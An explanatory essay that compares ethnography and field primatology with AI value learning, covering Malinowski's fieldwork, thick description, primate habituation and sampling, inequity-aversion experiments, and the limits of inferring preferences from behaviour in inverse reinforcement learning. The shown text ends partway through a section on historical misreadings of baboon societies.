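# What ethnography and field primatology teach about learning another group's values without harm

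## How do fieldworkers learn what a group values?

Ethnography is the study of a community by living in it for a long time, taking part in its activities, talking with its members and writing fieldnotes. Field primatology is the study of monkeys, apes, lemurs and their relatives in the places where they live. Both kinds of fieldworker want to know what a group cares about and how it expects its members to behave, but they start as outsiders and can't assume they know either. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem, because they want their systems to act in ways that people approve of, and nobody has a complete list of those ways.

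Values, norms, habits and stated rules are easy to confuse. A value is something a person or group treats as worth pursuing or protecting, and it can differ from what they usually do. A man may value his health and still smoke. A norm is behaviour that a community expects of its members and maintains socially, for example by correction or punishment. Queuing at a bus stop is a norm if people mutter at anyone who pushes in. Nobody enforces a habit, so a commuter who always takes the same seat offends nobody by taking another. A stated rule is one that somebody has put into words, such as a sign that forbids cycling on a footpath. If everyone cycles past the sign and nobody minds, the community has no norm against cycling there.

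### Living in the village

Many early anthropologists never met the peoples they wrote about. James Frazer, the Scottish author of *The Golden Bough*, sent questionnaires to missionaries and colonists and based a theory of human belief on their replies. Nelson points out in *Doing Fieldwork in Cultural Anthropology* that such reports could be incomplete, because converts answering a missionary's questions would probably have kept quiet about any older rites they still practised.

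The founding case for the alternative is the Polish anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski's work in the Trobriand Islands, off eastern New Guinea. He was studying the kula, a system in which islanders make long sea voyages to exchange shell armbands and necklaces. *Argonauts of the Western Pacific* (Malinowski, 1922) lists three expeditions between August 1914 and October 1918, totaling a little over two and a half years. He spent some of that time on other islands and on the New Guinea coast, so Nelson's figure of nearly four years among the Trobrianders is too high.

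Malinowski's first attempt, on the south coast of New Guinea, went badly. He lodged in a white resident's compound, visited the villages, handed out tobacco and talked in pidgin English. He took a census and wrote down genealogies, but all of it "remained dead material" because he could get nobody to explain it. In the Trobriands he pitched his tent in the village of Omarakana, far enough from other Europeans that when he was lonely he had only the villagers for company. Quarrels, meals, attempted cures and deaths now happened near his tent, and he could ask about them while people were still too excited to be discreet.

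He also had to learn the language. At first he wrote down translations of what people told him, but he found that these lost the features that made a statement worth keeping. As his command of the language improved, he wrote down more phrases exactly as he heard them, until he was taking all his notes in Kiriwinian.

Participant observation means learning a way of life by taking part in it while recording it. Malinowski joined in games, went along on visits and walks, and sometimes put his notebook away. He repeatedly broke local etiquette, and villagers who knew him well told him so, until he had some feeling for good and bad manners. Such rebukes are very useful to anyone trying to learn norms, because they reveal both what is expected and that someone is willing to uphold it.

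An informant is a member of the community who explains it to the researcher. Malinowski thought it useless to ask informants for general principles, such as how they punish criminals. But a real case got people arguing, taking sides and voicing indignation, and from many such cases he could work out a rule that no one had stated to him. He wrote that an ordinary member of a European church or army, like the Trobrianders, could not describe how the whole institution works.

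Informants can also contradict one another. When Nelson arrived in a small community in northeastern Brazil to study Indigenous land tenure, one man said there were no Indians there, only Brazilians, and another angrily disagreed. Nelson eventually dropped the original plan and studied the disagreement.

Malinowski wanted fieldworkers to start a field diary early, because observers stop noticing small peculiarities once they are familiar. He wanted the diary to cover dull days as well as ceremonies, and to record both usual conduct and departures from it, so that readers could see the range of what was normal. He insisted on separating what he had witnessed, what people had told him and what he had inferred, and he printed a table of the kula events he had seen so that others could check his account. He also used drafting as part of his method, outlining the kula at least half a dozen times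 during and between expeditions and finding new gaps in his evidence each time.

### What people say, do and punish

Finally, fieldworkers compare what people say with what they do and what they punish. Malinowski's *Crime and Custom in Savage Society* (1926) describes the case that taught him how much these can differ.

Early in Malinowski's stay in the Trobriand Islands, a youth of about sixteen named Kima'i fell from a coconut palm and died. Malinowski was so absorbed in recording his first Trobriand funeral that he paid little attention to another youth's wounds or to the hostility between two villages. Only much later did he learn that Kima'i had killed himself. Kima'i had been involved with a maternal first cousin, which broke the rule of exogamy forbidding sexual relations and marriage within one's clan. People had known and disapproved but done nothing. Then a rival who had wanted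 to marry the girl accused him of incest in front of the whole community.

When Malinowski asked about exogamy in general terms, Trobrianders expressed horror at any breach and told him that sores, disease and even death might follow. When he collected actual cases, he found that breaches were not rare, and most of his informants boasted of having committed this offence or adultery. Trobrianders also had an established magic for undoing the supernatural penalty. So long as a couple were discreet and nobody stirred up trouble, neighbours gossiped but did nothing more. The seriousness of a breach also depended on how closely the couple were related. Incest with a sister was almost unthinkable, with a first cousin very serious, and with a distant member of the clan a minor matter. Marriage within the clan was more serious than an affair, and he knew of only two or three existing cases.

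The rule that people stated was therefore stricter than the norm they upheld, which was closer to "not with near kin, and not so openly that somebody has to act". But the stated rule still mattered. Trobrianders judged other people by it, and they invoked it when they turned on the guilty pair after a scandal broke.

The people being studied could also compare what outsiders preached with what they did. Some of Malinowski's Melanesian friends believed the missionaries who preached brotherly love, and could not reconcile this with the news of the First World War. They concluded that the white man was a tremendous liar, but were not sure whether he was lying about his morals or about his battles.

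### Thick description

An onlooker could accurately have described Kima'i's death as a fall. Malinowski explained that a Trobriander who killed himself this way was admitting guilt and accusing those who had driven him to it, so that his kinsmen might take up a vendetta. An account that includes this is a thick description, which gives what an act means to those involved as well as the movement an onlooker sees.

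The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz made the term "thick description" famous, having taken it and its standard example from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, Geertz (1973) asks the reader to imagine two boys who each rapidly contract the right eyelid. One has a twitch. The other is deliberately winking at a particular person to send a specific message, using a code they share and without anyone else noticing. A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends, and may have practised at home in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement each time, which is all that a thin description includes. A thick description also includes whether the boy was twitching, winking, mocking or rehearsing.

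Geertz added a case from his own notes, a story about events in 1912 that an informant told him in Morocco in 1968. Robbers attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen, killed two of his guests and took his goods. Local custom entitled him to several times their value, so he rode out with a Berber sheikh, seized the robbers' flock, and came home with sheep that both sides had agreed were his. The French officers who controlled the area took him for a spy and locked him up. Anyone could see that Cohen had the sheep, but understanding what he was doing with them required knowing a code that the French did not share.

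The story also shows that an ethnographer may be far removed from an event, in this case by more than half a century and at least one retelling. Geertz acknowledged that what anthropologists call data "are really our own constructions of other people's constructions" of what those people are doing.

Geertz argued that culture is public, since a wink, for example, depends on a public code. He rejected a view he quoted from the anthropologist Ward Goodenough, that a culture is whatever one has to know or believe in order to behave acceptably to its members. On that view, an ethnographer's job is to write rules that would let a stranger pass for a local. Geertz thought this wrongly located culture in people's minds. He also noted that the view's supporters could never settle whether their rules captured what people really thought or only reproduced the same results by other means.

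### Watching animals

Primatologists have a harder start because their subjects run away. They usually begin with habituation, which means exposing wild animals to people repeatedly and neutrally until the animals stop fleeing and appear to ignore them. In the procedure Williamson and Feistner (2011) describe in *Habituating primates*, the same one or two observers go out as often as possible, in the same clothes, and let the animals see them from beyond the distance that causes flight. They sit or crouch, make a recognisable sound to announce themselves, and never hide or creep up. Over the months, the animals typically move from panicked flight through quiet avoidance, curiosity and display to no obvious response, though even then they may not be truly indifferent.

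Where nobody hunts or feeds them, bushbabies get used to observers in less than an hour, some baboons in two to five months, and chimpanzees and lowland gorillas in five to fifteen years. Some researchers have sped this up by provisioning, which means feeding wild animals so that they come close enough to watch. Malinowski used tobacco for a similar purpose with the people he studied. But feeding animals alters the behaviour that researchers came to see. At two Tanzanian sites, it changed how chimpanzees spent their time and how aggressive they were.

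In *The Habituation Process in Two Groups of Wild Moor Macaques (Macaca maura)*, Hernández Tienda, Majolo and colleagues (2022) measured how macaques in Sulawesi, Indonesia, got used to researchers. The team spent about 120 days with each group, never fed the monkeys and never approached within 10 metres. Over time, the monkeys reacted neutrally more often and fearfully less often. They were calmer when more than one researcher was present, contrary to the standard advice and the team's own prediction, so the general rules may not carry over from one species or site to another.

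By the end, the team could identify every animal except the infants in two groups, one of 56 and one of 41. Primatologists recognize individuals by their faces, ears, coats, scars and missing fingers. An observer who can't tell individuals apart can record that one monkey threatened another, but not that the same female always gives way, or that the group turns against one male for something it tolerates in another.

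Field studies still build on the American primatologist Jeanne Altmann's work on what observers should write down. Many observers noted whatever caught their attention, a practice that Altmann (1974), in *Observational Study of Behavior*, called ad libitum sampling. Suppose that the males and the females in a group each fight ten times in a day, but the observer notices nine of the males' fights and only three of the females' because the males are louder. Her notes would wrongly show males fighting three times as often as females.

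Altmann gave examples of how such records can be biased. A chase brings even well-hidden animals into view, while a low-ranking male may mate where neither his rivals nor the observer can see him. She also suspected the midday peak in social activity in her own baboon data. She and her co-worker had been more likely to take their break when nothing interesting was happening, so the middays they recorded tended to be lively. Other researchers had tried to correct such records by measuring how often each animal was visible and adjusting the totals. Altmann argued that this could make the bias worse, because an animal can be visible without its behavior being recorded.

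Her preferred remedy for many questions was focal-animal sampling. The observer picks an individual in advance, follows it for a set period, records every instance of the chosen behaviours, and notes how long the animal was in view. In scan sampling, the observer checks at fixed intervals what each visible member of the group is doing. In *Observation methods in animal behaviour*, Mielke, Testard and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated groups, where they knew the true answer. Focal sampling gave better estimates of short, rare behaviours, and scans did better with long, common ones. Ad libitum notes are still useful for recording rare events and finding ideas to test.

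Punishment is easier to notice than a breach that nobody punishes, so field notes that record only striking events will mostly show norms being enforced. To claim that a group punishes an act, an observer has to know how often the act gets no response. Malinowski had the same difficulty when he studied exogamy, because he learned of the scandal without searching but had to look for the affairs that people tolerated.

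### What only people can tell an observer

The main difference between the two kinds of fieldwork is that people can explain themselves and their objections, while other primates cannot. Research on animal norms has still grown a good deal in recent decades, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* records. *In search of animal normativity* (Westra and colleagues, 2024) defines its subject as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community", and an observer can look for such a pattern by watching what happens to individuals who deviate. But nobody can check a description by reading it back to a chimpanzee. A macaque can object to an observer's presence by threatening or fleeing, and Hernández Tienda and colleagues retreated when one showed distress, but these reactions don't show whether the observer's conclusions are right. The Trobrianders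 could tell Malinowski that he had misbehaved and why, but their general statements about exogamy misled him, so an interview adds evidence without settling the matter.

### How AI systems learn norms

Value learning means training an AI system to infer what people want or approve of from their behaviour, judgements or words. A language model, which is trained on large amounts of text, learns much of what it picks up about norms from that text, since people constantly write about what is rude, generous or unforgivable. Developers then ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train the model further so that it is more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Developers can also write principles down and train the model to judge and revise its answers against them. Another approach starts with behaviour, as a primatologist must. A program takes a person's choices and searches for the goals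 that would best explain them. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) borrows Geertz's vocabulary to criticise much current practice as "thin", because it draws values from behavioural signals and stated preferences without the context that anthropologists spend one to three years in the field to acquire.

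## Why does watching behaviour not settle what a group values?

Suppose an observer has watched a villager give away half his harvest every autumn for twenty years. The villager may be generous, or he may hate parting with the grain but fear what the neighbours would say. He may expect them to feed him in a bad year, or he may do as his father did without ever having thought about it. Each explanation attributes different values to him, yet all of them fit the observer's notes, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

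More watching sometimes helps. If the villager keeps everything in years when nobody is around to see, generosity looks like a less likely motive. But philosophers, primatologists and computer scientists have found cases where more watching helps much less than hoped, because the observer has to assume something about how others think before she can work out what they want.

### Translating a stranger

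In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any she knows, without an interpreter or dictionary. He called her task radical translation. A rabbit runs past and a local says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" and tests her guess by saying "gavagai?" on other occasions to see whether people agree. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so speakers would agree on exactly the same occasions whichever of these they meant. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as that, but first she has to decide which local expression means "the same", and a different decision would support a different translation of "gavagai".

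Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever be inclined to say and still contradict each other. He also thought that there was then no fact about which manual was right. Many philosophers reject this second claim, but even if they are right, a fieldworker may not be able to tell which manual is correct by listening.

In practice, linguists just write "rabbit". Quine advised translators to suspect any translation that makes people say absurd things, because the translation is more likely to be bad than the people are to be that silly. The philosopher Donald Davidson built a theory around this advice. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), he pointed out that what people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, and an interpreter starts out knowing neither. His solution, the principle of charity, is for her to assume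 that their beliefs are mostly true and consistent, as far as she can judge, and to work out the meanings from there.

Davidson's example involves two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which differ in where the smaller mast stands. A ketch sails by and your companion calls it a handsome yawl. He may have misjudged the position of the mast. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently from you.

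Charity gives the interpreter a starting point. Without it, she could defend any translation of any sentence by supposing that the speaker had a strange enough belief. Davidson thought she had to be charitable, because if she finds a speaker wrong about nearly everything, she has no reason to think she has understood him. He later extended the argument to desires and evaluations.

But charity can also hide real mistakes. In "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973), the philosopher Richard Grandy described a party guest named Paul who says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of Paul is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only man who does have a martini is out in the garden, where Paul hasn't been, and he happens to be a philosopher. An interpreter who wants to make Paul's beliefs true should take him to mean the man in the garden, which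 is silly. Grandy suggested that an interpreter should instead expect people to believe what the interpreter would believe in their position, including any mistakes.

Charitable interpretation can also hide disagreement about values. The philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner criticised his colleagues for this in "Concepts and Society" (1962). He imagined a society that uses the word "boble" for anyone brave, upright and generous, and also for anyone who holds a certain privileged position. A charitable ethnographer would remove the inconsistency by recording two meanings. She would then miss that the shared word gives the privileged credit for virtues they needn't practise. If a local protested that a cowardly lord was not really boble, she would take this as a confusion between the two meanings rather than a disagreement about values.

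### The Azande and their oracle

Anthropologists and philosophers have argued for decades about witchcraft among the Azande of central Africa. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande in the late 1920s and published *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* in 1937. When an old granary collapsed on people sitting in its shade, the Azande knew that termites had eaten the supports. They invoked witchcraft to explain why it fell just when those people were underneath. To find out who was responsible, they gave poison to a chicken and asked the poison a question, taking the bird's death or survival as the answer. They then checked the answer on a second bird, wording the question so that the opposite result would confirm it.

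Evans-Pritchard ran his own household by this oracle for a time and found it as satisfactory as any other method he knew. But he also stated that witches, as the Azande conceived them, could not exist, and he noticed a contradiction in their beliefs. The Azande held that witchcraft was a substance in the body that a man inherited from his father and that an autopsy could reveal. If one man was proven to be a witch, all the men in his clan should therefore have been witches too, since they were related through the male line. The Azande could follow this argument but didn't accept its conclusion and showed little interest in the problem.

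In "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964), the British philosopher Peter Winch objected to this way of judging them. He argued that Evans-Pritchard had treated the oracle as failed science, when it played a different role in Zande life, and that an outsider who pressed the Azande into a contradiction was pursuing a question that wasn't theirs. He suggested that Zande magic partly expressed an attitude to how much crops and lives depend on chance. The political theorist Steven Lukes replied in "Some Problems about Rationality" (1967) that everyone must share some standards. If a people had no concept of negation and no objection to contradiction, an observer could not work out what they believed. The anthropologist Robin Horton argued in the same year that African religious thought does aim to explain and predict events, much as science does.

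This disagreement is partly about what the oracle was for, which is a question about values. A man who poisons a chicken to discover who is harming him has a goal that most people would share, but a poor way of pursuing it. If he does it to settle a quarrel in a way his neighbours will accept, he has a different goal and quite a good method. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, and to credit the man with better reasoning she may have to change the goal she attributes to him. The use of a second bird to check the result is some evidence that he wants to discover the truth, since people who wanted only a ceremony would hardly need to guard against a wrong answer. Lukes seems right that an observer must use some of her own standards, but this doesn't tell her which goals to measure the Azande against.

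### Cucumber, grapes and disappointment

Primatologists have the same difficulty. In *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), Brosnan and de Waal reported an experiment in which pairs of brown capuchin monkeys sat side by side and traded tokens with a person for food. When both received cucumber, they accepted it 95% of the time, according to the news story *Monkeys Demand Equal Pay* (2003). When one monkey got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the other often refused to trade, left the cucumber or threw things. Science News' *Unfair Trade* reported that the clearest protests came when the neighbour got the grape for nothing. Brosnan and de Waal interpreted the refusals as objections to unequal pay.

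On that reading, a monkey compares its own reward with its neighbour's. But it may simply have seen a grape and wanted one. To check this, the experimenters included trials with the grape in an empty cage, and found that a real partner still made a difference. They tested only five monkeys, though, and some later teams found no such difference.

Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017), in *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*, proposed that the animals were objecting to an experimenter who gave them poor food but could have given them good food, and that the partner was irrelevant. The team tested nine chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo with an apparatus that either a person or a machine could operate. When a chimpanzee took a tool out of a slot, good food dropped into a trap and poor food landed on a table. The animal could reach the poor food only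 by putting the tool back, and the team counted a refusal if it did not do so within 30 seconds. Each animal did two 24-trial sessions with a partner who was getting the good food and two alone.

Chimpanzees refused food in 26.1% of trials when a person handed it out and 2.4% when a machine did, and they refused most often when the person served them and no partner was there. If they were objecting to inequality, they should have refused more often when a partner was doing better, whoever or whatever handed out the food. Engelmann and colleagues considered whether the chimpanzees were trying to get better treatment next time, which would be pointless with a machine. They thought this unlikely because the chimpanzees hardly ever begged or threw the tool, and mostly went and sat in a corner.

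The result is striking, but each animal met either the person or the machine, so the main comparison is between two groups of four or five chimpanzees. Disappointment with a person is also a social reaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may show that the animals expect certain treatment from others, even if they have no idea of equal shares.

Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, then pooled the raw data from 23 experiments of this kind, with 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. They asked three things of the data:

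| Comparison | Odds of refusing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A partner gets a better deal, against all other trials | 1.3 times as high | 0.97 to 1.7 |
| Better food is on show, against trials without it | 1.7 times as high | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A partner gets a better deal, against trials where better food is only on show | 1.0 times as high | 0.7 to 1.4 |

The odds here are converted from the paper's logarithmic coefficients. The last row matters most because it isolates the effect of the partner, and there is no sign of such an effect across all species. The team planned only the first comparison in advance. The team also couldn't tell disappointment with the food from disappointment with the person, because only two of the studies used a machine.

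The evidence is thin for capuchins, the species with which this research began. The last comparison rests on 30 monkeys in three studies, and the interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.3, so a partner's grape could more than double the odds of refusal or slightly reduce them. "No evidence" is a fair title, but the result doesn't prove that capuchins don't care what a partner gets.

The pooled data also left out dogs, because most dog experiments count how many commands an animal obeys before it gives up. McGetrick and Range (2018), in *Inequity aversion in dogs*, reviewed work on more than 140 dogs and concluded that dogs don't mind a partner getting better food, but do react when the partner gets food and they get none. Radovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, ran both the token exchange and the social disappointment task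 and found that bonobos do object to unequal rewards. So the question is still open for some species. The experiments with a machine and empty cages showed that the refusals alone gave little support for a sense of fairness. That was a natural first interpretation because a person given the cucumber might feel unfairly treated.

### What would show a norm

Even if an observer knew why one monkey refused, she still wouldn't know whether its group had a norm. Animals can behave alike without one, so Westra and colleagues want evidence that the reactions of other members keep the behaviour going. Animals may all gather at the only waterhole in a dry landscape because they are thirsty. They may also copy their neighbours, even if nobody objects when one of them doesn't.

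The evidence can come from bystanders, who may attack, avoid or stop cooperating with an animal that deviates, or favour one that conforms. It can also come from the conforming animals, if they stop conforming when nobody can see them. Westra and colleagues illustrate this second test with an experiment in which researchers taught a top-ranking female captive chimpanzee to trade one kind of token for carrot. Most of the lower-ranking chimpanzees discovered that another token would earn them a grape, which they preferred, but they kept choosing carrot, and nobody knows why. Westra and colleagues propose letting them choose in private. If they then choose grapes, the presence of the others probably explains why they had chosen carrot.

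Some researchers want stricter evidence in the form of third-party punishment, in which an animal that has lost nothing punishes the offender. *The emergence of human prosociality* cites an experiment in which chimpanzees collapsed a food table when another animal took their food, but did nothing when it took food from others, even relatives. Westra and colleagues accept such punishment as evidence but don't require it, since fear of retaliation by the victim could also sustain a pattern of behaviour. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes takes a similar view in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*. In her view, newcomers to a monkey group would show a simple kind of norm if they ate what the others ate because the others rewarded them for it or punished them for eating something else. This causal link is hard to establish, since seeing conformity and punishment in the same group doesn't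 show that one produced the other.

A study of infanticide shows how much this framework requires. In *Chimpanzees' Bystander Reactions to Infanticide*, Rudolf von Rohr, van Schaik and colleagues (2015) showed films to 17 chimpanzees in two Swiss zoos to find out whether chimpanzees have a norm against harming infants. One film showed strange chimpanzees attacking and killing infants, another showed chimpanzees hunting a small monkey, and a third showed adults fighting. They also showed a calm film of nut cracking to get the animals used to the screen. Each film lasted eight minutes and repeated its scenes six times so that low-ranking animals had time to see them.

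The team predicted that the infanticide film would make the chimpanzees look longer and upset them more. They did look much longer, four times as long according to The New Daily (2015). The hunting film makes it unlikely that they were only reacting to violence against something small, and the researchers also ruled out the screaming as the cause. But the chimpanzees were not generally more agitated, judging by how much they scratched, yawned and paced. After that prediction failed, the researchers suggested an explanation that may be right, which is that chimpanzees may notice violations among strangers but save their emotions for their own group.

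Westra and colleagues call the study suggestive but say it gives no direct evidence of social maintenance. Chimpanzees look longer at things they don't expect, and a chimpanzee can be surprised by something that nobody forbids. At least two of the viewers had killed infants themselves. The viewers also had no way to punish the killers on the screen or warn anybody off, so the experiment could not have shown a norm being upheld.

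Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues cite cases in the wild in which bystanders screamed, barked and took risks to defend a mother and her infant. But *Intra-community infanticide in wild, eastern chimpanzees* describes a morning in 2016 when an adult male took a six-day-old infant from its mother and began to eat it. Three other adult females were in the party, and nobody intervened. Perhaps that group had no norm against infanticide, or perhaps the females were unwilling to fight an adult male. To tell these possibilities apart, Westra and colleagues suggest recording signs of arousal, such as heart rate or skin temperature, alongside behaviour. If weak and strong animals both show arousal at a violation but only the strong ones step in, the weak ones may well have noticed and held back.

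### One harvest, three villagers

One kind of uncertainty would remain even after the better experiments that primatologists can hope for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a paper about inverse reinforcement learning, in which programs infer people's goals from their choices.

They split a person into two parts. The reward function *R* gives a score to each action in each situation, and stands for what the person wants. The planner *p* turns those wants into actions, and includes all the person's skill, bias and stupidity. Together they produce a policy, π, which lists what the person does in every situation:

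*p*(*R*) = π

The observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assumed that she knows it perfectly and can predict everything the person will ever do, but she still has to work out two unknowns from one known.

Take the villager again, and suppose the observer has managed to watch him in secret. When his neighbours can see him he gives away half the harvest, and when they can't he keeps it all. Let *R* give 1 point for each of these actions in its own situation and 0 points for the alternative. Then −*R* gives −1 and 0. Three very different men would behave in this way:

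| Planner | Reward | When neighbours are watching | When nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest score | *R* | Gives half, since 1 is more than 0 | Keeps all, since 1 is more than 0 |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest score | −*R* | Gives half, since −1 is less than 0 | Keeps all, since −1 is less than 0 |
| Indifferent: follows a fixed list and ignores the score | Anything at all | Gives half, because the list says so | Keeps all, because the list says so |

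Three villagers could give in public in exactly the same way and still want different things. One wants to be seen giving and acts accordingly. Another wants not to be seen giving, but consistently acts against his own wishes. The third gives out of routine, and might want anything or nothing.

The trick with the minus signs works for any planner *p*. Let −*p* be the planner that responds to each reward as *p* would respond to its negative. Then −*p* acting on −*R* does the same as *p* acting on *R*, because the two minus signs cancel. For any reward, there is also an indifferent planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. By watching the villager in secret, the observer ruled out the possibility that he is rational and wants to give whether or not anyone sees him. But adding more situations will only make each of the three rows longer, without ruling any of them out.

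This matters once somebody acts on the answer. A machine built to help would carry the first villager's sacks to the village square but stop the second villager from going. Armstrong and Mindermann borrowed a result about such a machine's regret, which is the gap between what it achieves for the person and the best it could have achieved. If every reward is still possible, then whatever the machine does, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

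### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an observer can't rule out the anti-rational villager by choosing the simplest explanation. They measured the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that would write them out.

Any pair that fits the villager reproduces his behaviour when the planner is applied to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The pair with the indifferent planner is almost that simple, because it is little more than a list of what he does and a reward of zero. The observer can also use the list to build a reward that gives 1 point to whatever the villager does, and pair it with a planner that chooses whatever earns the most points. That pair is almost as short, and it makes him perfectly rational by definition. The anti-rational version of any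 pair adds only two minus signs.

A believable account of the villager is probably longer, because it has to include his mistakes, such as giving too much when his brother-in-law asks and regretting it by spring. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which people's bids for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and shifted more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of somebody's wants and mistakes would need thousands of facts like that. They argue that the believable account is longer but do not prove it, since a proof would need an exact definition of a believable account, which nobody has. The rest of their argument also depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the believable account is a single character. Their result holds for languages in which simple operations, such as putting a minus sign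 in front of something, take only a short program.

Evidence about how the villager's brain reaches decisions might show that it does not follow a list, and so rule out the indifferent planner. But somebody would still have to say which parts of the process are his wants and which are his mistakes.

### What has to be added

People constantly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly, and nobody can derive them from observation alone. Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption.

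The usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make mistakes at random and make serious ones less often. This rules out the anti-rational villager, but it gives wrong results for anyone whose mistakes are regular. If he gives too much every time his brother-in-law asks, the program will treat the gifts as evidence that he is fond of his brother-in-law. Programmers can build in particular biases, such as putting too much weight on the present, if they know which ones he has. They can also watch him at a task where they already know what he wants, such as buying seed as cheaply as possible, learn how he plans from that, and assume that he plans his gifts in the same way.

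The observer can also ask him. But his answers are behaviour too, and an anti-rational man who wanted to tell the truth would lie every time. To use what he says, she has to assume that he is mostly sincere and knows his own mind. Malinowski's experience with informants on exogamy suggests that she should trust answers about particular cases more than statements of principle. If neighbours scold a man for giving too little, she likewise has to assume that people scold what they dislike. Fieldwork would be impossible without these modest assumptions, but they can mislead an outsider because ideas of what is sensible vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour.

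Later researchers have studied how much can be recovered under some assumption. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a person is noisily rational in a known way, an observer can recover the reward almost completely by watching them pursue the same goals in sufficiently different environments. Learning the planner from data has been less successful. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* that it could work better than wrongly assuming someone's biases, but that the approximations needed to make the planner learnable reduced accuracy by more than this improved it.

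An observer's assumptions will never be exactly right, so the effect of a small error also matters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that in the worst case a tiny error about how people behave can produce an enormous error about what they want. They also found conditions under which the error about what people want stays in proportion to the error about how they behave. An observer who is slightly wrong about how well the villager plans will then be only somewhat wrong about why he gives away his grain.

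## How have careful observers misread the groups they studied?

The villager with the harvest is imaginary, but trained observers have also drawn wrong conclusions from real events in real societies. In four of the best-known cases, two involving baboons and two involving people, each observer went wrong at a different point between seeing an act and saying what the group valued.

### The baboons of Monkey Hill

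In 1925 London Zoo released about a hundred hamadryas baboons onto an artificial rock called Monkey Hill, which measured 100 feet by 60 (Russell and Russell, 1968). The zoo had wanted only males, because visitors liked their manes and large teeth, but six of the 97 animals were female, according to the popular website Priceonomics. That made about fifteen males to each female, and many of the animals were strangers to one another. The philosopher Vinciane Despret recounts in *Culture and Gender do not Dissolve into how Scientists “read” Nature* that 27 adults died in the first six months, most with wounds from recent fights.

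In 1927 the zoo tried to calm the colony by adding 30 females and five adolescent males, and the fighting got worse. Males pulled females back and forth until they killed them, then fought over the bodies. By 1931, 64% of the males and 92% of the females brought to the hill had died. Disease killed some of the males, but nearly all the females died violently. Only one of the 15 infants born there survived.

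Solly Zuckerman, a young South African anatomist, studied the Monkey Hill colony in 1929 and 1930 and published *The Social Life of Monkeys and Apes* in 1932. He inferred that sex holds primate societies together. He argued that females were fertile all year round, so males stayed with them permanently and competed to possess them, and that males ruled because they were bigger. He applied this to monkeys and apes in general but not to people. A politician and a psychologist were less careful, and in 1938 they used Monkey Hill as evidence that humans are naturally inclined to war.

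Zuckerman thought that the basic unit of many primate societies was a male "overlord" with several females and their young, as The Spectator (1981) noted. This was one thing he got right about wild hamadryas. Molinaro, Minier and Jaffe (2021), in *Using social network analysis to inform on the process of one‐male‐unit formation*, put the one-male unit at the core of hamadryas society.

But wild males seldom fight to the death over females. The Swiss zoologist Hans Kummer and his team studied hamadryas baboons in Ethiopia from 1961 to 1977 and found four levels of society, according to Times Higher Education's *Marriage and monkey business* (1996). Families belong to clans, clans to bands, and several bands may share a sleeping cliff, so dozens of males live close to one another's females. To find out how they avoid fighting, Kummer's team let one male watch from a cage while another male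 from his troop spent a short time with an unfamiliar female. Once released, the onlooker left the pair alone, even if he was the dominant male.

On Monkey Hill, the males did not know each other and the females had no settled partners, so the males had few existing bonds to respect. Zuckerman could see how much the males wanted females, but the zoo had removed the conditions under which they hold back. He mistook a crowd of strangers for a normal society, and then took one unusual species as a guide to all the others. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy complained that until very recently primatologists had continued to treat a stereotype resembling the hamadryas as the norm for primates.

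### Savanna baboons and their males

Zuckerman had worked mostly in a zoo, but field studies did not correct him at first. In the late 1950s the American anthropologist Sherwood Washburn and his student Irven DeVore watched savanna baboons in Kenya. They saw big males threatening each other and taking the best food, and inferred that a ranking of adult males gave the troop its structure, kept the peace, protected mothers and gave the top males most of the offspring. In their model, females had no lasting ranks and were important only while they were with an important male. The zoologist Stuart Altmann later described the females and infants as "also-rans in the story" in The University of Chicago Magazine (1995).

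The baboons that the British zoologist Thelma Rowell watched at Ishasha, in Uganda, in the early 1960s behaved very differently from the model. Males rarely fought, and old females chose the day's route. In the model, males covered the troop's retreat from predators, but these baboons all ran for the trees, with the strongest males in front and the females carrying infants at the back.

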